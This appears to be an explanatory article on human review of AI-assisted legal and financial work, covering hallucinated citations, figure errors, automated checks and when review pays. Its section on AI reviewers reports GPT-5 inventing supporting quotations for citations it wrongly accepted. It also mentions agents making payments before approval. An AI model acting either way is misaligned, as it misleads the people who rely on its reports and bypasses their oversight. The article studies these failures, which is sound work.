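# Human review and domain experts in AI-assisted legal research and financial work

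## What is a human review checkpoint, and which errors should it stop?

A human review checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a named person examines the work, or a sample of it, and can change or reject it before it moves on. Such checkpoints are much older than AI. A law partner reads a junior's memo before it goes to the client, and one bank employee prepares a payment that another must approve. Lawyers, banks and analysts now also use AI to find court decisions, write briefs, extract figures from company accounts and prepare transactions, and it produces this material faster than people can read it.

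Some AI output is wrong but looks like competent work. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI "hallucinations", which are false statements that a system presents as fact. The tracker listed 2,203 matters, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support.

### How the systems write, search and act

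A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this process looks up facts. *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), published by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, quotes the company's technology expert Pablo Arredondo as saying that the same process produces both hallucinations and good answers. US case citations follow a rigid format (two party names, a volume, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year), so a model trained on thousands of them can produce a correctly formatted citation whether or not the case exists.

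Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" because of how they are trained and graded. Most tests give an admission of uncertainty no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing raises the score. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two further explanations from the literature. One is a mathematical argument that every language model must produce false output on some inputs. The other is a training method that rewards answers people like, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

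Demir tested the guessing directly with CaseHOLD, a set of excerpts from court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and a model has to pick from five candidates the holding (the point a court decided) that the case is cited for. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as a sixth option. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly inexpensive models running at low reasoning settings, so the range is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

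Newer models do not reliably hallucinate fewer citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Around 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also put more citations into each document, so there is more to check even when the rate falls.

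With retrieval, software searches a database of court decisions or company filings before the model writes, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The model can then quote and link to real text, but it can still pick the wrong passage, misread it or make claims it doesn't support. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those products have changed since, so the figure is best taken as proof that retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations.

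An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, using tools such as search, spreadsheets or payment systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, distinguishes an agent's action-space (which systems it can reach, and whether it can change them or only read them) from its autonomy (how much it decides the steps itself). An agent with access to a payment system can do damage directly, while one that can only read filings does damage through what people later do with its summary. Agents also carry mistakes forward. In IMDA's example, a hallucinated inventory figure early in a supply chain leads later steps to order too much or too little.

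### Four forms of checkpoint

Approval before release is the strictest form of checkpoint. Nobody files the brief or transfers the money until the reviewer agrees.

In escalation, a rule or software flags certain items for a person to examine, and the rest go through. For an agent, the rule is an approval trigger, a stated condition under which it must stop and ask. IMDA suggests triggers for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, unusual behaviour (for example, a delivery route twice as long as the median), and limits that users set, such as a maximum purchase price. Escalation saves reviewers a lot of reading, but they don't see errors that aren't flagged.

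In sampling, a person checks some of the items and judges the rest by them. This shows whether a process is going wrong in general, but it catches only the individual errors that fall in the sample.

An audit done after the work has gone out counts as a checkpoint only if the auditor can still correct or reverse what happened. Otherwise, it is a way to learn for next time.

Firms mix these forms. IMDA describes Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent writes a diagnosis and a proposed fix, and an engineer must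 sign off before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

### Finding errors, assigning responsibility, keeping a record

People use human review checkpoints to find errors, to establish who is responsible for the work, and to record what the system produced and who saw it. They often talk as if one step achieved all three.

A person can be responsible for a document without checking it, as a case reported in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) shows. A law clerk read a lawyer's first draft and caught fabricated quotations in it. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to correct them, then filed the brief without rereading it. The filed brief contained seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The judge held the lawyer responsible, fining him $1,000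 and sending him on a three-hour course. The clerk's review had caught real errors, but it covered only the first draft.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list correction and accountability among several separate roles for a human in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that a legal rule that always blames the reviewer creates a scapegoat without making the work safer. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises solicitors to treat AI-generated material as part of the matter record, the file that a firm keeps on each case. That record helps to reconstruct a mistake later, but keeping it does not detect errors.

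### From a research question to a court brief

Two invented cases illustrate the errors. In the first, a shop owner in New York may renew a lease by giving six months' notice but sends the notice three weeks late. The landlord refuses to renew, and the owner's lawyer asks an AI research tool whether a court can excuse the delay. The tool returns an answer with a list of court decisions. A junior lawyer turns the answer into a memo, and a partner uses the memo to write a brief, which the firm files in court.

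The most obvious error is a fabricated citation, which is a made-up source or quotation. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and when the court asked for copies, they supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. A less obvious kind of fabricated citation pairs a plausible case name with the reference number of a different, real case. Liu and colleagues found one in a Pennsylvania filing, where the database number given for "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

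A misquotation changes the words of a real passage. Liu and colleagues built a test example in which a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" becomes one that "resides within those exclusions". The meaning stays the same in that example, but one changed word in a contract or statute may do more harm.

An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not say what the writer cites it for. In the lease case, the tool might cite a real New York decision for the rule that courts excuse short delays, when the judges decided only a question about rent. In an example from *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of legal agents, an answer cites Article 1062 of a civil code for the rule on a couple's joint debts, but the article deals with their joint property.

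The remaining legal errors can occur even when the source is real and accurately described. Superseded authority is law that no longer holds, such as a decision that a higher court has since overturned. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that Charlotin's database has a category for it. Wrong jurisdiction means law from a place or level that does not bind the court, such as a California decision cited as if it settled the New York lease. Omitted adverse authority is the hardest to see because nothing on the page is false. The brief cites three decisions that excused late tenants but omits the one, from the court that matters most, that refused. A judge needs to know more than whether a cited case exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that all these errors belong under one question, whether the authority justifies the claim given the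 jurisdiction, date, forum and status of the source, and it counts authority the answer omitted as well as authority it cited.

### From company filings to a payment

In the second case, a manufacturer asks a bank for $20 million to replace an older loan. An agent reads the company's filings, extracts the figures and drafts a credit memo, which the bank's credit committee uses to decide whether to lend. If the committee approves, the agent prepares the payment.

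The bank lends only where debt is at most 4.5 times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), and it counts lease obligations as debt. The company has $240 million of borrowings, $60 million of lease obligations and $60 million of EBITDA over the last twelve months. The correct ratio is (240 + 60) / 60 = 5.0, so the bank should refuse the loan. Each of the following errors would lead the bank to approve it.

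| Error | What happens in the memo (in $ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong period | EBITDA comes from the year before, when it was 75 | 4.0 |
| Wrong unit | The lease table is in millions, the debt table in thousands, and the agent adds 60 to 240,000 | 4.0 |
| Wrong entity | EBITDA of 120 comes from a larger company with a similar name | 2.5 |
| Wrong accounting definition | Debt leaves out the leases | 4.0 |
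| Faulty formula | The agent divides by a two-year average of EBITDA, 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Bad assumption | EBITDA includes 10 of future savings that no document supports | 4.3 |

Banks seldom publish their mistakes, so the evidence that these errors occur comes mainly from tests. *Fin-RATE* (2026) and *FinSAgent* (2026), two studies of questions about company filings, use much the same categories, and *FinSAgent* adds inference beyond what the documents justify. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models for figures from US filings, each supported by a word-for-word quotation. Among 944 wrong answers with a genuine quotation containing the figure, 57% had the wrong scale or unit and 30% came from another period or column of the right line. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, the model found the correct line, which holds four figures,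 but returned −2,874 instead of 3,145, a mistake a tired analyst could also make. The study has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and larger models may do better.

The most common type of error seems to depend on how much the system has to find for itself. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) required systems to search the web for data and compute ratios from it. Most models gave the right formula more than 70% of the time, but the best system reached the right final answer in only about 40% of cases, and the main obstacle was collecting the data. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) tested models on questions about card agreements and found that they often retrieved the relevant clause correctly. In 35 of 50 errors, the models had the right concept but used the wrong formula or contract rule, such as applying a penalty interest rate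 when its conditions had not been met. Models can also state a bad assumption outright, as in *FinChain* (2025), where one wrote "Assume 500M shares" and valued a company on that basis.

Two types of error do not change the ratio. An omitted risk is a fact that should be in the memo but is missing, such as that one customer buys 40% of the manufacturer's output and its contract ends next spring. An unauthorised action is a step the agent does not have permission to take. IMDA distinguishes it from an erroneous action. Even a payment of the right amount to the right company is unauthorised if the agent sends it before the committee has voted.

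### What makes an error serious

The first consideration is how much loss an error could cause, which the type of error does not determine. A fabricated citation in a footnote may lead only to an embarrassing letter for the shop owner's lawyer, but the owner may lose the shop if the same citation is central to the argument. The bank's unit error matters because it changes which side of 4.5 the ratio falls on. A similar error would have changed nothing if the correct ratio had been 3.0. Demir notes that a wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while a needless "none of these" makes a lawyer do one more lookup. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how many extra lookups are justified to avoid one wrong citation.

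Mistakes become harder to undo once people outside the firm have received the work or acted on it. Anyone can correct a memo that is still inside the firm. A lawyer can withdraw a filed brief, but the judge may still remember it. A bank that has paid out $20 million by mistake has to ask the recipient to return it. IMDA identifies actions that create further obligations, such as signing a contract, as especially hard to undo.

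Mistakes often harm people other than those who made them. Liu and colleagues observe that when lawyers skip the check, the checking falls to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia case that Thomson Reuters describes, a judge trusted a draft order from one side's lawyer, and its invented citations became part of a court order against the other side. Courts also make such errors themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports a Mississippi case in which a law clerk's AI tool put a non-existent decision, the wrong parties and made-up statutory text into a temporary restraining order. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the later injunction in the case and sent the matter to a different judge.

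Errors also differ in how long they go unnoticed. An opponent with a legal database can find a non-existent case in minutes. An omitted decision comes to light only if someone on the other side knows the field, and an omitted risk in a credit memo may stay hidden until the borrower stops paying. Charlotin's database of court matters therefore over-represents errors that are easy to notice, which are not always the ones that do the most harm. It covers matters in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged, and he states that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger.

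## Which errors do automated checks catch, and which do they miss?

An automated check is a test that software runs without human judgement. Checks range from looking up a case in a database to having a second AI model review the first model's work. They take little time or money, so it makes sense to run them first and have a human reviewer deal with the remaining errors.

### How often the tools are wrong

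In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers advertised research tools as avoiding hallucinations by retrieving real sources. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims in a preregistered study, fixing their questions before seeing any results. They put over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% mentioned earlier come from this study and were lower than GPT-4's. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, either refusing to answer or citing no proper source.

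These figures are now mostly out of date, but the definition of a hallucination behind them is still useful. Magesh and colleagues judged answers on both correctness and groundedness. A false answer states the law incorrectly. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A misgrounded answer cites a source that doesn't support it, even if its statement of the law is right. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, for a claim that was probably wrong as well. A promise that every link leads to a real document doesn't rule out either kind of error.

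The study compared the products with GPT-4 and not with lawyers, so it doesn't show whether a junior associate would have made fewer mistakes.

In the *FinDeepIndicator* test on company filings, the best system reached the right final answer in only about 40% of cases. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, scored whole pieces of work instead of single answers. The five tasks included extracting the terms of a debt issue, writing a company profile and comparing takeovers. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 means that the work needs minor edits or spot checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.31, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.30 and GPT-5.5 scored 4.09. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that anyone can download, scored 3.15.

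These scores deserve some caution because Ahuja is a single independent researcher and four AI models did the scoring. The models' scores for how useful the work was to a decision-maker had an average correlation of only 0.52, close to the highest for any of the seven dimensions. The study's more useful contribution may be its list of faults that a banker notices on first reading but a question-and-answer test misses: a claim without a source, a derived figure that does not reconcile with its inputs, a skipped step, or material the model added without support.

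### How the checks on citations work

A citation lookup first extracts each citation and splits it into parts, such as the party names, volume, law report and page. The software sends the volume, report and page to a database and compares the case name that comes back with the one in the brief. If nothing comes back, the case may be fabricated. If a different name comes back, the reference is real but belongs to another case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, note that a lookup can find these two faults, but detecting wrong page references, misquotations and misrepresented holdings requires the text of the opinion.

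The main weakness of a lookup is that the database may be incomplete. CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, returned no result for 132 correct citations in a test set that Liu and colleagues built. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, partly because it looked for the missing cases elsewhere. A missing record is therefore a reason to search a second database, not proof that a case is fake.

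Quotation matching searches the cited opinion, ideally the cited page, for the words between quotation marks. The software has to ignore harmless differences such as line breaks and bracketed capitals, but not differences in wording. In *Nai v. National Asset Mortgage*, a case that the legal software company Filevine describes, a lawyer quoted a time limit as running "from the date of the first occurrence of the violation". The statute does not contain the word "first". The lawyer used the altered text to argue that the other side had sued too late for two tax years. A program that accepts a quotation when most of its words match would have accepted this one.

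Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still good law. It collects later decisions that cite the case, classifies how each treated it (for example, followed, criticised or overruled) and attaches a warning signal if the treatment was negative. The leading US citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Thomson Reuters. Filevine (2026), which sells a competing product, points out that a signal usually covers the whole opinion, while a lawyer may rely on only one passage. A citator also has no link to follow when a later court undermines a rule without citing the case it came from.

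Filevine's tool also searches for later opinions that discuss the same point. Filevine's chief executive claims that it performs at least as well as the established citators (Ambrogi, 2026, *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite*). CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law, so a checker that relies on it alone can't check for that.

A support test gives an AI model the sentence from the brief and the text of the cited page, and the model assesses whether the page supports the sentence. Unlike the other three checks, this requires something like legal judgement.

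Products combine these checks in different ways. In *Fighting Hallucinations*, Black, who works for a legal software company, lists one tool that compares citations with public databases, another that applies fixed rules, and a third that looks citations up in a database and also uses AI to analyze quotations and holdings. A green tick from the first tool may mean only that a case exists.

### A legal paragraph with five errors

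Suppose the AI research tool writes this paragraph for the New York shop owner who sent the renewal notice three weeks late. All the cases are invented.

> New York courts excuse a late renewal notice when the tenant would otherwise forfeit a valuable lease (*Arden v. Pell*, 2009). Such a loss is "a penalty that equity will not allow" (*Boyd v. Crane*, 1998, at 214). The landlord must prove that the delay caused harm (*Dorn v. Ellery*, 2014). A tenant who has paid for improvements needs no excuse for the delay (*Finch v. Gale*, 1987).

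*Arden* does not exist. Page 214 of *Boyd* has "need not allow" instead of "will not allow", so the court left judges a choice. *Dorn* decided only how much rent a tenant owed. *Finch* supports the last sentence, but a higher court overruled it by name in 2003. The paragraph also leaves out *Hale v. Irwin*, in which the court that would hear the shop owner's appeal refused to excuse a three-week delay.

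| Planted error | Citation lookup | Quotation match | Citator | Support test by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation (*Arden*) | Catches | No text to search | Finds no record | No text to read |
| Misquotation (*Boyd*) | Misses | Catches | Misses | May catch |
| Unsupported citation (*Dorn*) | Misses | Nothing to match | Misses | Usually catches |
| Superseded authority (*Finch*) | Misses | Nothing to match | Catches | Misses |
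| Omitted adverse authority (*Hale*) | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

No single check catches all the errors in the first four rows. All four checks miss *Hale* because they start from the citations on the page. A person or a tool has to research the question again to find it. If the lawyer fixed only the four errors that the checks can catch, every remaining citation would be sound, but the shop owner could still lose.

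### How well models judge whether a source supports a claim

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from US court opinions (about 2,000) and legal briefs (about 750) and introduced controlled errors. For the easiest errors, Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. For harder errors, Verma used another case from the same document, but only in the court opinions. For the hardest, Verma kept the right case and changed only the page number. Fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then judged whether each citation supported its sentence.

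The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the cases from the same document. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models that caught more errors often flagged more correct citations too. Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to check that quoted words were on the page and not to accept a page just because its topic was right. The results below are for court opinions.

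| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

At these rates, in a document with 100 citations, five of which point to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would catch about three of the five errors and wrongly flag about 12 of the 95 correct citations. With the stricter prompt, it would catch about four errors and wrongly flag about 19 correct citations. Someone would have to check every flag to find out which ones are right.

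Models' explanations can make missed errors harder for reviewers to notice. In one test item, the brief quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the altered citation pointed to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation with the explanation that the page "explicitly says" something similar, and supplied a sentence that was not there. It invented a justification like this for roughly two-thirds of the errors it missed. A reviewer who reads the explanation without opening the page would probably believe it.

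The study has no proper human baseline, only a small validation exercise in which three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection. They agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. This suggests that people also find some of these citations debatable, and that a few of the models' "misses" may not be errors.

Liu and colleagues tested something closer to a working citation checker. Their test set, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 excerpts, mostly from federal appeal briefs written before 2022, with errors planted in half of the brief excerpts. Without search, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors. As an agent with access to legal databases and the web, it found 84.4%. The agent caught 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page references, and about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code,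 Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8% of the errors, but about three-quarters of its flags were right.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak result for page references largely to limited access. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, since official page numbers are often behind commercial databases' paywalls. Better access would surely help, but Verma's results suggest it would not be enough. The models in that study were given the text of the cited page and still accepted many wrong page references.

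Length also limits automated checks. GPT-5 had 30 steps for each excerpt, and the median excerpt contained only two citations, yet 36.7% of the fabrications, mismatched names and misquotations it missed were missed because it ran out of steps. The longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000 citations. The agent did find more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made before these tools existed, including a case cited to volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276.

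### Filevine's count of 174 severe errors

Filevine, a vendor, has also published a figure that may look like a detection rate. It announced that its legal team checked 2,073 citations in 68 filings that courts had already sanctioned, and "confirmed 174 severe errors" that the filing lawyers had missed. In the company's more carefully worded original evaluation, the tool verified 61.8% of the citations, flagged 38.2% for a lawyer to review, and classed 8.4% of all the citations (174) as severe. "Severe" generally means a mischaracterised holding, or a citation to a wrong or non-existent case.

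Filevine also notes that some of the flagged items needed independent verification and were not confirmed hallucinations. The team compared the tool's output with the errors that judges had named in their orders, but judges did not always list every error, so the company says it did not measure a full detection rate or a false-positive rate. The count shows that the tool produces many flags on filings known to be bad, but not how many errors it missed, how many of the 174 were real, or how many flags it would raise on a good brief.

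### How the checks on figures work

The simplest check on numbers is to recalculate them. Code applies the stated formula to the inputs shown in a document and compares the result with the document's figure. This catches arithmetic errors but not incorrect inputs. Ahuja recommends having code, rather than the language model, do the original calculation too.

Reconciliation compares a figure with the record it should have come from. Inside a company, that record is the ledger, the master list of its accounting entries. A bank assessing a borrower usually has to use the borrower's filings instead. The software matches each figure to its record by company, line item, period and unit, then lists any difference above a set tolerance.

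Range and unit checks test whether a figure is plausible. They convert amounts to the same unit and flag values outside set limits, such as a profit margin above 100% or revenue that has grown a thousandfold in a year. They miss errors that leave the figure plausible.

Quotation matching also works on filings, but less well. Nandula's test showed that a model can quote a filing word for word and still take the figure from the wrong column or mistake thousands for millions.

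### A credit table with five errors

The manufacturer from the earlier example wants to borrow $20 million, and the bank lends only if debt, including leases, is at most 4.5 times EBITDA. This time, the agent's memo contains several errors. According to the heading, all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Line in the memo | Memo | Correct | Planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 480,000 | 480 | Wrong unit: the filing reports thousands |
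| EBITDA, last twelve months | 75 | 60 | Wrong period: this is the year before |
| Debt | 240 | 300 | Wrong definition: leases are missing |
| EBITDA next year | 90 | No supported figure | Bad assumption: 20% growth that no document supports |
| Debt / EBITDA | 2.7 | 5.0 | Faulty formula: divides by next year's EBITDA |

The checks would produce these results:

| Planted error | Range and unit check | Recalculation | Reconciliation to the filing | Quotation match |
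|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | Catches | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Wrong period | Misses | Misses | Catches if it compares periods | Misses |
| Wrong definition | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Bad assumption | Misses | Misses | No record to compare | Flags the missing source |
| Faulty formula | Misses | Catches | No record to compare | Nothing to match |

Omitting the leases is the most dangerous error here. The filing lists borrowings of 240, so the memo's figure matches it, and the label "Debt" looks reasonable. A program would catch the error only if someone had given it this bank's definition of debt.

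Correcting the other errors still leaves the decision wrong. Recalculation fixes the formula and gives a ratio of 240 / 75 = 3.2. Reconciliation then fixes the period and gives 240 / 60 = 4.0, which is still under the limit. Only someone who adds the leases gets 300 / 60 = 5.0 and sees that the bank should refuse. By then the memo has passed several checks, which may make it look more reliable than it is.

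Software can detect that the 20% growth assumption has no source, but whether that growth is reasonable depends on the manufacturer's customers, prices and competitors.

### AI models as reviewers

A second AI model can read the whole memo and could in principle notice any of these errors. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that whether it does depends heavily on the model and the material it is given.

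In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, to review them. Every paper kept the evidence that contradicted its errors. For example, an abstract might claim that a method was 2.5 times faster while the results section still gave 2.25. A credit memo whose summary disagrees with its own tables would have a similar error. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when instructed to check claims against tables and figures.

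The models also gave higher scores than human reviewers did. For one group of papers in the wider study, the human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 out of 10, while the models' averages were 7.0 or more when they read the papers' text. Showing the models the figures as well raised their scores slightly and made them worse at finding errors.

Both models have openly available weights and are well behind the best systems of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a bank could buy today. Pixtral-Large also suggested the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, although Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and found 92.1% agreement. The human reviewers had read the papers without the planted errors, so the study did not measure how many of those errors people would have found. Its results still show that a fluent review with a high score is no evidence that the reviewer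 checked the numbers.

The other experiment found the opposite fault. AI agents often hand over their work with a procedural trace, a description of the steps they say they took. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a thorough-looking trace would fool an AI reviewer into approving bad work. They used 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations were right and half broke exactly one requirement. The researchers call these compliance tasks, but the evidence came from Yelp reviews rather than from law or finance.

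Five AI models reviewed the recommendations, with traces that ranged from nothing to a long account with a claim that the requirement at issue had been double-checked. The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the trace, but three of the five also rejected more of the correct ones when a trace was included. Qwen3-next-80b was the worst, rejecting 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with the longest one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

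To explain this, Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a reviewer tells good work from bad (sensitivity) and how readily it rejects work (the criterion). If H is the share of bad work it rejects and F the share of good work it rejects, sensitivity is z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A lower criterion means readier rejection. Across the five models, after a correction for rates close to 100%, sensitivity was 2.42 with no trace and 2.68 with the longest trace, while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58. With the longest trace, the reviewers were about as able to recognise errors as with none, but they rejected work more readily.

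Much of the suspicion arose because the Yelp excerpts behind the figures above did not name the restaurants they described. About 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that the evidence could not be matched to an option. Adding the names eliminated this complaint and cut Qwen's wrong rejections under the longest trace from 96% to 65%, but the rest of the effect remained. Qwen's reported confidence did not help identify its mistakes, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

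False alarms waste people's time by sending good work back to them. Without restaurant names, and with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, moving from no trace to a detailed one would catch seven more bad items per 1,000 and wrongly reject 105 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The reviewer in this experiment could always see the disproving evidence, so the high detection rates may not carry over to a lease obligation in a footnote that nobody passed to the reviewer. For the credit memo, the advice would be to label every extract with its company and period, and to try leaving out the agent's account of how careful it was.

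### Why two models may miss the same error

A second model helps most when it catches errors the first one missed. Suppose each of two models finds 60% of the errors in a set of briefs. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors will get past both. If they miss the same errors, 40% will get past both, the same share as with one model.

There are several reasons to expect two models to miss some of the same errors. They may rely on the same shortcut, such as treating a page on the right topic as support for a claim. In Verma's study, every configuration from all three developers was much worse at catching wrong pages than wrong cases. In Alharbi's, under the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades" where the tables showed it improving. Models can also share a gap in their data. If both search CourtListener, both will lack the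 cases and page numbers missing from it. And if the second model reads only the extracts that the first one chose, it won't have a lease table that the first one left out.

These results show that the models struggle with the same types of error, but only an item-by-item comparison of their answers would show whether they miss the same individual errors. Some differences between the models are clearly useful. Given only text, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen2.5-VL caught only 1%. Alharbi suggests that a mix of different models may do better than either one.

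A different kind of check may help more than another model. In Verma's test, GPT-5 wrongly accepted some pages when the brief contained a word-for-word quotation. In 92% of those cases, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search would have flagged the citation.

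## When is human review of a step worth its cost?

Human review costs money, so it makes sense only where it prevents a larger loss, on average, than it costs. Six quantities decide this:

- *p*, the probability that an item contains an error
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of errors that the reviewer finds
- *L*, the loss from each escaped error, beyond what it would have cost to fix in time
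- *c*, the cost of reviewing one item
- *a*, the false-alarm rate, or the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly questions
- *k*, the cost of each false alarm

Review pays when

*p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · a · k*

The left side is the average loss that review prevents per item. The right side is the cost of the review plus the average cost of false alarms.

Suppose an AI system summarises loan agreements for a bank, and 5% of the summaries contain a serious error. A review costs $150 and catches 60% of these errors, and each missed error costs the bank $20,000. The reviewer also questions 10% of the correct summaries, which wastes $200 each time. Review then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $600 of losses per summary and costs $150 + 0.95 × 0.1 × $200 = $169. If a better system makes errors in only 0.5% of summaries, the benefit falls to $60 while the cost stays at about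 $170. With these figures, review is worth its cost only if the error rate is above about 1.4%.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from invoices, bank statements and other financial documents. Under this rule, review is worth its cost when the probability that a figure is correct is below 1 − *r* − *c/L*, where *r* is the probability that it is still wrong after review. For the loan summaries, *r* is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% and *c/L* is 0.75%, so review is worth its cost for any summary that is less than 97.25% likely to be correct. The threshold changes with the loss, the cost and the reviewer's skill, so a single confidence threshold for all items will be wrong for many of them.

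Both rules use averages, which can be a poor guide when one error could ruin a firm. Lonkar suggests also setting a maximum error rate for critical details such as amounts, signs and account numbers, and applying it however good the other results are. A court or regulator may also require a review that costs more than it saves.

### How much of an agent's cost is human oversight?

A common claim is that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running AI agents. *Why Most Enterprise AI Agent Programs Overspend, and What Actually Fixes It* (Chapalgaonkar, 2026), a blog post for the software company meshIQ, attributes the figure to McKinsey and applies it to "real deployments" in general.

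In McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), the figure for human oversight applies only to an AI agent that handles customer service in banking. McKinsey says oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of that agent's variable run costs, while tokens (the units of text that AI developers charge for) "frequently" make up 20% to 25%. The calculation leaves out fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey doesn't describe a sample or a method, so the figure is best taken as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of work. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from an executive at the database company MongoDB, repeats the figure and also limits it to customer service in banking.

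Even if the figure is right, banks may not be reviewing too much, because oversight could take up three-quarters of the variable cost and still prevent much larger losses. Its share also rises whenever tokens get cheaper. McKinsey advises reducing the number of exceptions that need a person and making each review simpler. For customer onboarding at a bank, it expects experts in risk and other areas to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs.

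### Review after an automated check

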